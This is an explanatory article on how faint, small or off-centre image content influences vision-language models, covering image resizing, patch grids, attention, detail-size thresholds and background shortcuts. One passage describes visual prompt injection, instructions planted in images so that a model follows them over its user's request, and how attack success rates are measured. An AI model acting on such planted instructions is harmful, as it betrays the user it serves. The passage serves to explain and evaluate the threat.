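# Faint, small and peripheral image content that influences multimodal AI models, and whether evaluations cover it

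## What are low-salience and peripheral image inputs, and how do they reach a model?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text or actions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to read receipts, answer questions about charts and operate computers from screenshots. The model receives the whole image, including parts that the sender never looked at. Low-salience content is image content that a person doing the task would be unlikely to notice because it is faint, small or blended into its surroundings. Peripheral content lies far from the centre of the image or outside the region that the task needs. Both matter because models sometimes miss a small detail that the right answer depends on, or change an answer because of an irrelevant one.

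For example, a user might give a model a screenshot of a 4K desktop (3840×2160 pixels) with a spreadsheet in the middle, and ask for the total of column C. The bottom right corner of the screenshot has one line of pale grey text, 12 pixels tall, on a white background, next to an icon 64 pixels square.

### Faint, small, peripheral, incidental

The pale line is faint because it contrasts little with its background, small because it takes up few pixels, and peripheral because of where it lies. It is also incidental if it has no bearing on the total of column C, which is probably the case.

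Any of these can occur without the others. A grey watermark across a whole page is faint but large and central, while a red dot in the middle of a chart is small but easy to spot. A banner along the top of a web page is peripheral but easy to notice. If a user asks how old the person in a photo is, the sofa behind that person is incidental, even if it is large and sharp.

An experimenter can measure contrast and size from the image alone, but judging whether something is incidental requires a question and an agreed right answer. If the pale line read "column C excludes March", for example, it would bear on the answer, and a model that ignored it would make a mistake.

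### Salience to a person, weight in a model

How salient image content is to people doesn't establish how much it will affect a model. Salience is how readily something draws the eye of a person doing a given task. Eye tracking can measure this, but not the content's weight in the model, which is how much the output would change if that part of the image were different.

People look at only parts of a scene. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded the gaze of 49 people on 200 photographs and found it concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26 of an image's 196 patches. They compared it with attention maps from four small captioning models they had trained. Those maps covered the equivalent of 91 to nearly all 196 patches, and they matched human gaze at 47% to 89% of the level at which one person's gaze matched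 another's. That level is itself low, a correlation of about 0.25, so even the best match was loose. The researchers list as a limitation that a person explores an image to find out what is worth describing, whereas a model takes in all 196 patches at once. The model therefore processes even corners that nobody looks at.

Large models can nonetheless predict quite well where people look. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) prompted two open models to point to the places they would examine in 4,887 scenes. When the task was to find an object that was present, Qwen3-VL-32B's points correlated at 0.73 with the fixations of people searching for that object and at 0.15 with those of people viewing freely. When the object was absent, the correlation with searchers' fixations was 0.45, which still suggests that the model had learned something about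 where objects tend to be. But these points are outputs, and a model that points to sensible places may still use other parts of the image. Attention weights that Zhang extracted from inside the models matched human gaze more weakly than the points did.

Models and people also differ in how faint a pattern they can detect. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) adapted a procedure from the psychology of vision to test eight open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model images of filtered noise at many levels of contrast and asked whether a pattern was present. They defined the threshold as the contrast at which half the answers were yes. Repeating this for coarse and fine patterns gives a sensitivity curve. The models' curves had correlations of 0.31 to 0.86 with the human curve, and none matched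 it in both shape and overall level. The models were mostly less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones. Rewording the question changed the results, so the exact thresholds are unreliable, but the models' sensitivity clearly differs from people's.

Models can also miss features that are obvious to people. In an older test cited by *UIGaze* (2026), GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scored 47.6% at spotting visually obvious features, such as the odd one out in a synthetic pattern.

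### Resizing and tiling

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as an image encoder, a lightweight adapter and a language model. Ordinary image-processing software prepares the image before the encoder receives it, and this step can determine whether small or faint content reaches the model.

If an image exceeds the model's limits, the software shrinks it by computing each new pixel from several old ones (resampling), which blends thin, pale strokes into the background. Resampling can also reveal a pattern that nobody could see at full size, and attackers can use this to hide content.

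Suppose the software reduces the screenshot to 1536×864, 0.4 times its original width and height. The 12-pixel text is now 4.8 pixels tall, which leaves fewer than five rows of pixels to distinguish an "e" from a "c". The icon shrinks from 64 to 25.6 pixels a side. With patches of 14×14 pixels, a common size, the image holds about 6,771 patches, and the icon covers the area of about 3.3 of them, or 0.05%. The icon's share of the image is the same as before, but it now has about 655 pixels instead of 4,096.

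Services differ widely in how much they shrink images. Anthropic's *Vision* guide lists two tiers of Claude models, each with its own limits. OpenAI lets developers choose a detail level for GPT-6 Astra, and the default keeps all but enormous images at full size. The Claude sizes below are Anthropic's own, and the GPT-6 Astra sizes are derived from OpenAI's published rules.

| Model and setting | Screenshot after resizing | Height of the 12-pixel text | Patches or visual tokens |
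|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 1456×819 | 4.6 pixels | 1,560 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 2576×1449 | 8.1 pixels | 4,784 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 512×288 | 1.6 pixels | 144 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | about 2,100×1,180 | 6.6 pixels | at most 2,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra, original (default) | 3840×2160 | 12 pixels | 8,160 |

So the same line of text may be legible or illegible depending on one parameter, and a test at one setting is little guide to another. Google's *Media resolution* guide instead describes a token budget for each image, roughly 280 to 2,240 tokens for Gemini 3 and 4, with a default of 1,120. If the default budget covers the screenshot evenly, each token covers a square about 86 pixels wide, which is larger than the icon.

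An image whose sides are both within the standard tier's length limit is still shrunk if it needs too many tokens. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1075×1520 pixels, which is reduced to 924×1307. The request still succeeds unless the developer has asked for an error. Screenshots from Anthropic's computer-use tool are an exception. The service rejects oversized ones, so the developer's own code has to shrink them.

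Other models cut the image into tiles. The models in *Qianfan-VL* (2025) use up to 12 tiles of 448×448 pixels, plus one view of the whole image resized to the same dimensions. The 12-pixel text would be about 2.5 pixels tall in that overall view, so the model could read it, if at all, only from the tiles. The encoder processes each tile separately, and a tile edge can cut through an icon. Tiling also changes the token count by a whole tile's worth of tokens at a time. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), the Qwen models instead resize the whole image and change the count in much smaller steps.

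### Patches, the encoder and visual tokens

The encoder divides what is left into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The patch boundaries don't depend on the image's content, so an icon 25.6 pixels wide on a 14-pixel grid touches four, six or nine patches depending on its position. Moving it by three pixels can change which strokes share a patch.

Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, tested how much such accidents matter by enlarging benchmark images or placing them on a larger white canvas, neither of which adds information. Llama-3.2-11B, an open model from Meta, got about half of the questions wrong on the original images. But it failed on every version for only 11.4% of all questions. For another 38.7%, it failed on the original but answered correctly on at least one variant. Some of those correct answers must be lucky guesses,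 since the model had many variants to try. Even so, a fair part of what looks like weak reasoning depends on how the pixels lined up with the grid.

Inside the encoder, every patch exchanges information with every other, so a vector that began as one corner of the spreadsheet ends up containing information from the rest of the screen. The pale text can therefore influence the vectors for other regions, and deleting the tokens over a suspicious region may not remove all of its effect.

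The adapter then projects the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside words. Each of these vectors, called visual tokens, represents one patch or a few merged patches. Qwen3-VL merges each 2×2 block of encoder features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), an 896×896 image becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, which uses 14-pixel patches, and 784 in Qwen3-VL, which uses 16-pixel patches. With 14-pixel patches and the same merging, the shrunken screenshot becomes about 1,700 tokens, and the icon covers less than the area of one token. Merging may preserve the icon's colour but lose its shape. For Claude, the standard-tier screenshot is 819 pixels tall, which is not a multiple of 28, so the software pads the bottom with blank pixels. The last row of tokens is therefore one quarter screenshot and three quarters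 padding.

### Attention in the language model

The language model produces its answer one text token at a time. At each layer, the current text token $i$ computes a weight for every visual token $j$ and for all the earlier text,

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the model derives from the two tokens and $d$ is their length. It then adds up the tokens' content vectors $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight. In most models a token can draw only on what comes before it. When the image precedes the question, as Anthropic recommends for Claude, the visual tokens therefore take shape without reference to the question. Whatever filtering for relevance takes place has to happen afterwards, when the text tokens draw on them.

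Token $j$ contributes the product $\alpha_{ij}v_j$, so the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ alone doesn't show how much the token mattered. A large weight on a near-zero vector adds almost nothing. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that models put high weights on a few visual tokens, mostly background, regardless of the word in question. Blocking those tokens barely changed performance, while blocking the same number of random visual tokens reduced it sharply. Researchers disagree about where these "attention sinks" come from. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) traces some of them to the encoder, where three to five tokens per image come out with unusually large vectors and then draw about seven times as much attention as the rest. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model makes little use of the encoder's outliers and forms its own sinks.

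An image area may influence a model even if it is blank or receives little attention. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked attention to the tokens over an object, which made models worse at locating it. Blocking attention to the blank padding lowered accuracy further. *Where To Look?* (2026) corrupted images and measured how much individual tokens affected the output. Several models had tokens with strong effects, but these were not reliably on the object in the question.

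The visual information needed to answer a question can also reach the language model without surfacing in the answer. Liu and colleagues examined the stored image vectors inside three open models and found that this happened for a third of the art-style questions in one benchmark. A wrong answer about a small detail is therefore weak evidence that the detail was lost before it reached the language model.

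Attention weights must sum to one, so more tokens mean more competition for weight. Schild and de Melo call this attention dilution, though their own results limit how much it explains. Padding an image along one side adds fewer tokens than padding it along both, yet it reduced accuracy more, by 5% to 18% compared with at most 10%. They attribute the difference to the stretched shape, which disrupts how models encode position.

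Some recent models receive visual tokens at more than one layer. In the DeepStack design, the tokens enter at the language model's input and again at deeper layers. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, supplied conflicting versions of the same image at these points and recorded which version the answer matched. In Qwen3-VL-32B, a contrary stripe direction at the deeper layers changed 20% of answers when the main image was sharp and 81% when only the main image was mildly blurred. Without the conflict, the same blur caused no errors, so an accuracy test would not have detected the deeper-layer input's much greater influence on the answer.

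### Two failures, and content that someone planted

A model can fail on the desktop screenshot in two opposite ways. It can miss small content that matters, such as the note that column C excludes March, or it can be influenced by content that should not matter, as when the icon beside the text changes how it reads the spreadsheet. Accuracy on questions about fine detail measures the first failure. Measuring the second requires comparing outputs with and without the content, because a model may be right for most images and still rely on the wrong part of them. Fixing one failure can also worsen the other, since the full-size setting that makes a footnote legible makes every other pale line on the screen just as clear.

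The second failure can be divided further by how the content got into the image. Unplanted content, such as a logo, a reflection or a previous reader's pencil mark, is there for ordinary reasons. Planted content is put there by someone who wants to change what the model does. Its best-known form is visual prompt injection, which means placing instructions in an image so that a model follows them instead of, or in addition to, its user's request. The mechanism inside the model may be the same for planted and unplanted content. Anthropic and OpenAI both state that their models do not process an image's metadata, so the pixels are the only part of the file these models can use to judge who put a line of text there and why.

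The standard measure for planted content is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which a manipulated input produces the attacker's defined outcome. If 12 of 100 doctored screenshots lead a model to report the attacker's total, the rate is 12%. The rate depends heavily on how the outcome is defined, since making a model mention a planted line is far easier than making it act on one. The rate should also be compared with a baseline. If the model reports the same wrong total for 5 of 100 clean screenshots, the planted content accounts for about 7 of the 12 percentage points. A low rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. At 1% per attempt, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

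## How small or off-centre can a detail be before a model misses it?

On a clean background, three commercial models from 2026 reliably find symbols that would be about 18 to 34 pixels across in a 4K screenshot. Of two older models in the same test, GPT-5.6 did about as well, while Gemini 3.8 needed symbols of about 88 pixels. Details must be larger in crowded images, or with any setting that shrinks the image further. A detail's position can also matter, but most of the evidence for that comes from older or smaller models.

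### Accuracy falls with size

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering*, tested whether the size of a detail affected accuracy in two versions of BLIP-2, an early open model. They asked questions about text in photographs and sorted them by how much of the image the answer's text took up. The better version got 36.8% right when the text filled at least 5% of the image and 19.9% when it filled less than 0.5%, a relative fall of 46%.

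A year later, an overlapping team found the same trend in all seven models it tested, including the best commercial ones (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*). On the text questions, accuracy differed between size groups by 9 percentage points for GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used image model, and by 22 for BLIP-2.

Small text in a photograph also tends to be blurry and surrounded by other text, so these figures don't isolate size. The 2024 team tested five open models on synthetic images of digits on white, varying one property at a time. When they varied the sharpness of the digits but kept their size the same, accuracy rose steeply between font sizes of 4 and 8 and then levelled off. This happened at the same point for all five models, which was also about where people could start to read the digits.

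Enlarging the digits without adding any detail still helped most of the models. The exception was Qwen-VL-Chat, whose developers had trained it on a lot of text in images. Clutter also reduced accuracy. With up to nine other numbers on the canvas, Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy stayed perfect at font size 12 but fell 10 points at font size 8.

### The cropping experiment

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tested whether size was a cause of the errors by asking each question twice, once with the original image alone and once with a close-up added. The close-up was the smallest square containing the answer, resized to fill the model's input. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for small text (under 0.5% of the image) and large text (at least 5%).

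| Model | Small text | Small text, with close-up | Large text | Large text, with close-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12 | 56 | 36 | 46 |
| InstructBLIP | 22 | 70 | 45 | 53 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39 | 70 | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen-VL | 56 | 70 | 69 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 76 | 69 | 72 |

With the close-up, every model did about as well on small text as on large text, or better. So the models had done worse on small text because of its size, not because the questions about it were harder.

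But a close-up spreads the text over more visual tokens, removes the surroundings and directs the model to the relevant region, all at once. If the software had shrunk the original image, the close-up also supplies pixels that the model never received. To test whether the models were attending to the wrong region, the team compared the attention on the answer's region with the attention on other regions of the same size. In most layers, the answer's region received more attention than average, and about as much when the model was wrong as when it was right. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses, as the previous section explained, but this result suggests that the models were not simply attending to the wrong region.

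### What a zoom adds

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated the remaining explanations. They collected 2,753 cases in which an open model of 7 or 8 billion parameters answered wrongly from the full image and correctly after a zoom. Then they kept the first look the same and tried cheaper substitutes for the zoom:

- giving the model the region's existing visual tokens again
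- removing the background, or encoding the region again at the same size
- enlarging the pixels that the model had already received.

A substitute counted as the explanation only if it fixed the answer and the same operation on a random region did not. If none of the three substitutes worked, they concluded that the model needed new pixels from the original file.

The third substitute, enlarging the pixels the model had already received, fixed the most failures. It fixed 47% to 73% of them even when the first look had 17 times fewer pixels than the original (about four times fewer along each side). Enlarging a random region fixed only 1% to 3%. Since enlargement adds no information, the detail in these cases had reached the encoder, but the model had failed to use it.

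Models needed new pixels more often when the software had shrunk the image more. At 17 times fewer pixels, they needed new ones in 23% of cases on V\*, a set of questions about small objects, and in 50% of cases on questions about text. At 4 times fewer, the shares were 12% and 23%. These shares are upper limits, because stronger enlargement resolved some of the remaining cases. Enlarging objects kept helping until they were 6 to 12 times as wide as in the model's first look at the image. Enlarging text stopped helping at about 4 times, and much further enlargement made it harder to read.

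The experiment gave the models the correct region, but a real system has to find it. When the models drew their own boxes on the heavily shrunk images, they covered the target for only 19% to 62% of questions. A model may attend more to the right region even when it cannot mark where that region is.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

An icon's share of the image is a poor way to compare models that resize images differently. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, instead use the number of visual tokens that an object spans on each side,

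$$S = \frac{ms}{t},$$

where $m$ is the object's width in the original image, $s$ is the factor by which the software resizes the image and $t$ is the width of a token in pixels. The 64-pixel icon on the desktop screenshot, sent to a Claude model in the high-resolution tier, has $S = 64 \times 0.67 / 28$, or about 1.5.

They gave each model a picture of a symbol and asked for the position of every copy on a canvas that also held similar symbols. The second column below gives the smallest $S$ at which a model found at least 90% of the copies and at least 90% of its reported positions were correct. The third column converts this to pixels on the 3840×2160 screenshot, using the resizing rules they measured and each service's default or best tier.

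| Model | Tokens per side needed | Equivalent width on the screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.64 | 20 pixels |
| GPT-6.1 | 0.57 | 18 pixels |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.63 | 26 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 | 0.76 | 88 pixels |
| Gemini 4 | 0.29 | 34 pixels |

Gemini 4 needs by far the fewest tokens, but each one covers more of the screenshot. By the team's measurements, Gemini pads an image to a square before dividing it, so one token spans about 116 pixels here, compared with 86 if the tokens were spread evenly over the screenshot. Gemini 4 and Gemini 3.8 receive the same number of tokens, so the newer model's gain comes from better recognition. The estimates are based on 12 scenes per model and have wide margins of error. They apply to symbols that the model is searching for and may not hold for a line of 12-pixel text.

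Real drawings are harder. On 34 architectural drawings, each sent as one image with a long side of at most 1,600 pixels, GPT-6.1 found 97% of the symbols, Gemini 4 85%, Claude Opus 5.5 83% and the open model Qwen3-VL 37%. On 60 large floor plans, GPT-6.1 found 63% and Qwen3-VL 5%. Cutting the images into overlapping pieces, so that every symbol spanned at least 1.5 tokens, raised Gemini 4's score on the drawings from 85% to 98%. It did not help GPT-6.1 on the floor plans, where its score went from 63% to 61%.

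Part of the remaining problem is how much a model must search at once. When Shi and colleagues combined eight pieces of a drawing into one image without shrinking the symbols, the share of symbols that GPT-5.6 found fell from 77% to 47%, although half of these images contained four symbols or fewer.

More pixels can even make a model less accurate. When GPT-5.6 processed 14 large drawings in its high-resolution mode with reasoning switched on, its F1 score, which combines the share of symbols found with the share of reports that are right, fell from 0.89 to 0.33. In that mode, the model often reported roughly the right number of symbols but in the wrong places.

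Zoom tools let the model choose which parts to enlarge. With one, GPT-5.6 scored 0.97 on the large drawings, compared with 0.91 when the researchers cut up the image for it. It zoomed about 11 times per drawing, and on several it first went over the whole sheet in a regular grid. Across all the drawings, Gemini 3.8 scored 0.64 with the tool and Qwen3-VL scored 0.21. Those two models counted the symbols about as well as before, but made mistakes when converting positions in a close-up to positions in the full drawing.

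Training can also teach a system when and where to crop. The method in *Learning to Look Again* (2026), which learns from crops that improved the answer, raised the average score of InternVL2.5-8B, an open model, from 52.3 to 64.3 over six benchmarks. But size is not the only obstacle. On very large satellite images, *UHR-Micro* (2026) found that a target's area affected how well models located whole objects but explained little of their trouble with parts of objects.

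### "Can't Find Waldo"

Schild and de Melo resized whole images without changing their content, whereas the studies above changed a detail's size within the image or gave the model a closer look at it. They took 200 image-question pairs from each of five benchmarks and tested ten models of 2 to 12 billion parameters at scales from 1.5 to 6 times the original.

The researchers enlarged the images in two ways. Interpolation stretches the picture by computing new pixels between the old ones, so each object covers more pixels but the same share of the image. Padding places the unchanged picture on a larger white canvas. The canvas can grow in width or height (one-dimensional padding) or both (two-dimensional), with the picture in the centre or the top left corner. White space does no harm in itself, since all the models did better when the researchers painted over everything irrelevant in a set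 of high-resolution images.

Plain accuracy can hide the effect of such changes, because new right answers may cancel out new wrong ones. The researchers therefore used two measures. The Area Under the Scaling Curve (AUSC) covers only the questions that a model answered correctly on the original image. If $\text{Acc}(T_j)$ is the share of these that it still gets right on enlarged version $T_j$, and there are $M$ versions, then

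$$\text{AUSC} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}\frac{\text{Acc}(T_j)+\text{Acc}(T_{j+1})}{2}.$$

A score of 1 means that the model kept every right answer. The Prediction Variance Score (PVS) covers the questions that it first got wrong:

$$\text{PVS}(T_j) = \frac{\text{number of first-wrong questions answered correctly on } T_j}{\text{number of first-wrong questions}}.$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right on the original images. Its answers on four enlarged versions might look like this:

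| Scale | Still right, of 5 | Newly right, of 5 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 30% |

The values of $\text{Acc}$ are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The averages of neighbouring values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so AUSC is 2.3 / 3, or about 0.77. The PVS values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and their average is 0.25. At scale 4 the overall accuracy is the same as on the originals, but the model misses one question it had answered correctly and correctly answers one it had missed.

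In the experiment, AUSC ranged from 0.51 to 0.89 and PVS from 0.29 to 0.49, depending on the model and the type of enlargement. The researchers take the PVS results to mean that many errors come from how the image was divided into tokens. That is probably true, but PVS doesn't correct for lucky guesses. A model that made a new random guess on each four-option question would score 0.25.

The most harmful type of enlargement differed between models. Pixtral-12B kept 89% of its correct answers under interpolation but 52% under centred one-dimensional padding, while Qwen3-VL-8B kept 68% and 84% respectively. A test that uses only one type would therefore miss some models' weaknesses.

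### Three proposed causes

Schild and de Melo propose three causes, the first of which is downsampling loss. When an image exceeds the model's token limit, the software shrinks it and fine detail disappears. Models lost up to 10% of their accuracy when images were padded in two dimensions, but those that keep images at their original size lost very little. This fits the explanation, because padding enlarges the canvas and other models have to shrink the picture along with it.

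Patch-boundary effects are the second. As the scale increases, the boundaries shift and answers can flip between right and wrong. But in the 2024 digit tests, most models read a number better when a vertical boundary split it between two patches, perhaps because the number then had more tokens. Horizontal boundaries, which cut through every digit, helped less.

The third is attention dilution, the competition for attention weight described in the previous section. The researchers saw Qwen2-VL-2B's attention spread into the blank areas of some images it got wrong after padding.

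The padding comparison counts against dilution by blank tokens as the main cause, because one-dimensional padding did more damage than two-dimensional padding despite adding fewer tokens. If a picture fills 256 tokens (16×16), doubling the canvas in one dimension gives 512 tokens, and doubling it in both gives 1,024. One-dimensional padding lowered accuracy by 5% to 18%. For Llama-3.2-11B, the AUSC was 0.57 with centred one-dimensional padding and 0.72 with two-dimensional padding.

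The researchers attribute the gap to the stretched shape of the canvas. The gap is much smaller in newer Qwen models (0.86 against 0.87 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B). LLaVA-1.5 is an exception because it did worse with centred two-dimensional padding. Extra tokens can't be the reason, since it turns every image into 576 tokens.

This doesn't rule out dilution as a smaller cause. The comparison also used only blank tokens, and real content may compete for attention more strongly. GPT-5.6's trouble with packed drawings is consistent with that, although the experiment didn't examine attention.

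### Off-centre details

Models usually did better with a picture in the centre of the canvas than with one in the top left corner. For models that don't resize, the corner keeps the original patch boundaries, so boundary effects alone would have favoured the corner. Schild and de Melo conclude that the models learned to favour central content. However, the difference in AUSC under two-dimensional padding was only 0.004 to 0.02 for nine of the ten models, and 0.08 for the other, LLaVA-1.5. Llama-3.2-11B did slightly better in the corner under one-dimensional padding.

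The 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues moved a three-digit number around an image. Qwen-VL-Chat, which had to pick it out from nine other numbers, was nearly perfect in most places, but its score differed by 58 points between its best and worst locations. Four of the five models tested had trouble when the number was on the right-hand side. The researchers suspect that text in the training images was mostly near the centre and seldom at the right or along the edges.

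It isn't clear how much of this remains in the leading models. The tests of GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 scattered symbols across the canvas, so their results average over position. A model could find 90% of the symbols overall and still do badly in one corner.

### Lost, or only unread

If resizing makes the desktop screenshots with and without the pale line of text identical, the line can't affect the answer. Whether this happens depends on the model and its settings, so a line lost in one system may be legible in another. A line too small to read may still leave a grey smear, which could influence the model, though not through the text's meaning.

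In most of the failures that Ge and colleagues studied, the model could answer correctly once the pixels it had already received were enlarged. A model may therefore have information about a small line of text even when it can't report the words.

A zoom tool can recover detail lost when an image was shrunk, but only if it crops from the original file instead of enlarging the shrunken copy. If a model zooms in this way on the bottom right corner of a screenshot, a pale line of text there may become legible and can then influence what the model does.

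## Which ordinary image details shift answers without any attack?

Background objects, unrelated pictures and the heading on a card have all changed models' answers in experiments, although nobody hid or optimised them. These results show that models rely on incidental content, but they are weak evidence about faint or tiny details, because a person could easily see the content in nearly all of the experiments.

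### A tag in the corner of horse photos

A model can learn to use an incidental detail that often appears alongside the right answer in its training images. Researchers call this a shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) documented a clear case in two image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed categories. Both classifiers, one a neural network and the other based on an older technique, recognised horses well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photos.

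The researchers computed heatmaps showing how much each pixel contributed to a decision. The network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos had a small tag giving their source. Removing the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag into a photo of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

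The tag was small and in the corner of the image, but legible. The problem went unnoticed because the test photos came from the same collection, so test accuracy was high. The network used a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding along the image borders, which was mostly plain blue in those photos.

How software prepares an image also affects whether a detail in the corner can become a shortcut. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a classifier that recognised cartons partly by Chinese-character watermarks in its training photos. Those photos often also had a date or web address in the bottom right corner, but the usual preparation cropped the edges off, so the model probably couldn't learn from that text. Vision-language models generally receive the whole picture, including the corners.

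Such a detail is useful to a model because it correlates with the answer in the training data, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed with chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. A network correctly identified an X-ray's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the labels that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at two hospital systems. When it was about ten times as common at one as at the other, the trained network did better on new images from those two systems than a network trained on balanced data, but worse on images from a third system.

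### How SpurLens finds background cues

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated the search for such cues in vision-language models. If the target is a fire hydrant, the program works as follows:

1. GPT-4 suggests up to 32 objects or background elements that often appear with hydrants, then filters out parts of the hydrant and anything hard to detect.
2. An object detector scores every photo for each suggestion, such as a road.
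3. For each suggestion, the program picks the 50 or 100 photos with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
4. The model under test answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether each photo contains a hydrant.
5. The program subtracts the share of yes answers in the low-scoring photos from the share in the high-scoring ones. It keeps the suggestion with the largest difference, called the spurious gap.

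The gap measures how much recognition depends on the cue when a photo contains a hydrant, and how much the cue leads the model to report a nonexistent one, an error known as object hallucination, when it doesn't. Llama-3.2-11B recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported nonexistent hydrants seven times as often in street scenes as in random images.

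The table gives the average percentage of yes answers across object categories in COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, no cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
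| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Recognition was 10 to 20 points lower without the cue, and false reports were roughly 5 to 23 times as common when it was present. These figures are for the most influential cue found for each object, so a typical background object would matter less.

This is also not a paired test, which would compare outputs on two images that differ only in the content under study, because a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller, darker or partly hidden. In a more controlled experiment, the researchers removed the patches covering the object before the encoder processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the missing object in 35% of COCO images with the cue and 15% of those without it. The shape of the hole may have revealed some objects, but that wouldn't easily explain the difference between the two groups.

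Five prompting strategies did not close the gap. One of them, telling the model to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds, raised LLaVA-1.6's false reports on images with the cue from 12.5% to 24.6%. Part of the dependence arises before the language model, because simple classifiers trained on an encoder's output also had a gap of about 6 points.

The cues were ordinary visible objects, such as a road or a bird feeder. People who checked a sample of the detector's results agreed with at least 90% of them. SpurLens doesn't sort cues by size, contrast or position, so its results don't show how a faint or peripheral object would affect a model's answers.

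### When context is a reasonable clue

Using a street to help recognise a hydrant isn't a mistake in itself. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds of a hydrant} = \text{odds in that kind of scene} \times \text{strength of the visual evidence}.$$

Context should matter a lot when an object is blurry or tiny and very little when it is clear. Suppose 20% of street photos and 1% of indoor photos contain a hydrant, and a blurry red shape is five times as likely to appear when a hydrant is present as when it is not. Given that shape, the probability of a hydrant is about 56% in the street and 5% indoors, so a model should answer differently in the two settings. If the object is clear enough to make the evidence 10,000 times as likely with a hydrant as without, the probability is at least 99% in both.

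Context becomes a poor guide when the questions are mostly about exceptions. A building inspector who asks whether a fire extinguisher is in its bracket wants to know about the bracket in the photo, not about brackets in general. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured how much this matters for 40 open models. Their method erases an object from a photo, leaves the things that usually accompany it and asks whether the object is there. As a control, it asks about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photo. The difference between the two error rates is the model's reliance on context, $R$. If $E_0$ is the model's error on ordinary questions and $d$ is the share of questions on which context points to the wrong answer, its predicted error is

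$$E = E_0 + Rd.$$

Context was misleading for about 2% of questions in test sets that asked about random objects, and for 80% in sets built around absent objects that the scene suggested. This share can change which model scores better. Suppose model A has an error rate of 4% on ordinary questions and model B has 8%, but misleading context raises A's error rate by 40 points and B's by only 10. In a test set where context is misleading for 2% of questions, A has the lower predicted error, at 4.8% against 8.2%. At 80%, B has the lower predicted error, at 16% against 36%.

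Real models differ in the same way. Across 18 of them, rankings by error on random objects and by hallucination of objects that the scene suggested were almost unrelated (correlation −0.15). On new images from two collections where most questions were misleading, choosing a model by predicted error instead of ordinary error cut the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%, but this method did not help on COCO.

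### An unrelated picture can be worse than none

*The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) tested the effect of removing or replacing the whole image. Thirteen open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images. Median accuracy was 85.4% with the correct image, 40.4% with no image and 36.1% with an image from another question.

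The unrelated picture lowered accuracy by a median of 5.0 points compared with no picture. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 8.6 points in 12 of the 13 models and rose by 0.2 in the other. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the consistency across models is better evidence than any single difference. Replacing the visual tokens with random noise lowered accuracy by a median of 2.1 points. Among the ten models with at least 3 billion parameters, the unrelated picture lowered accuracy more than noise did, which suggests that its content mattered.

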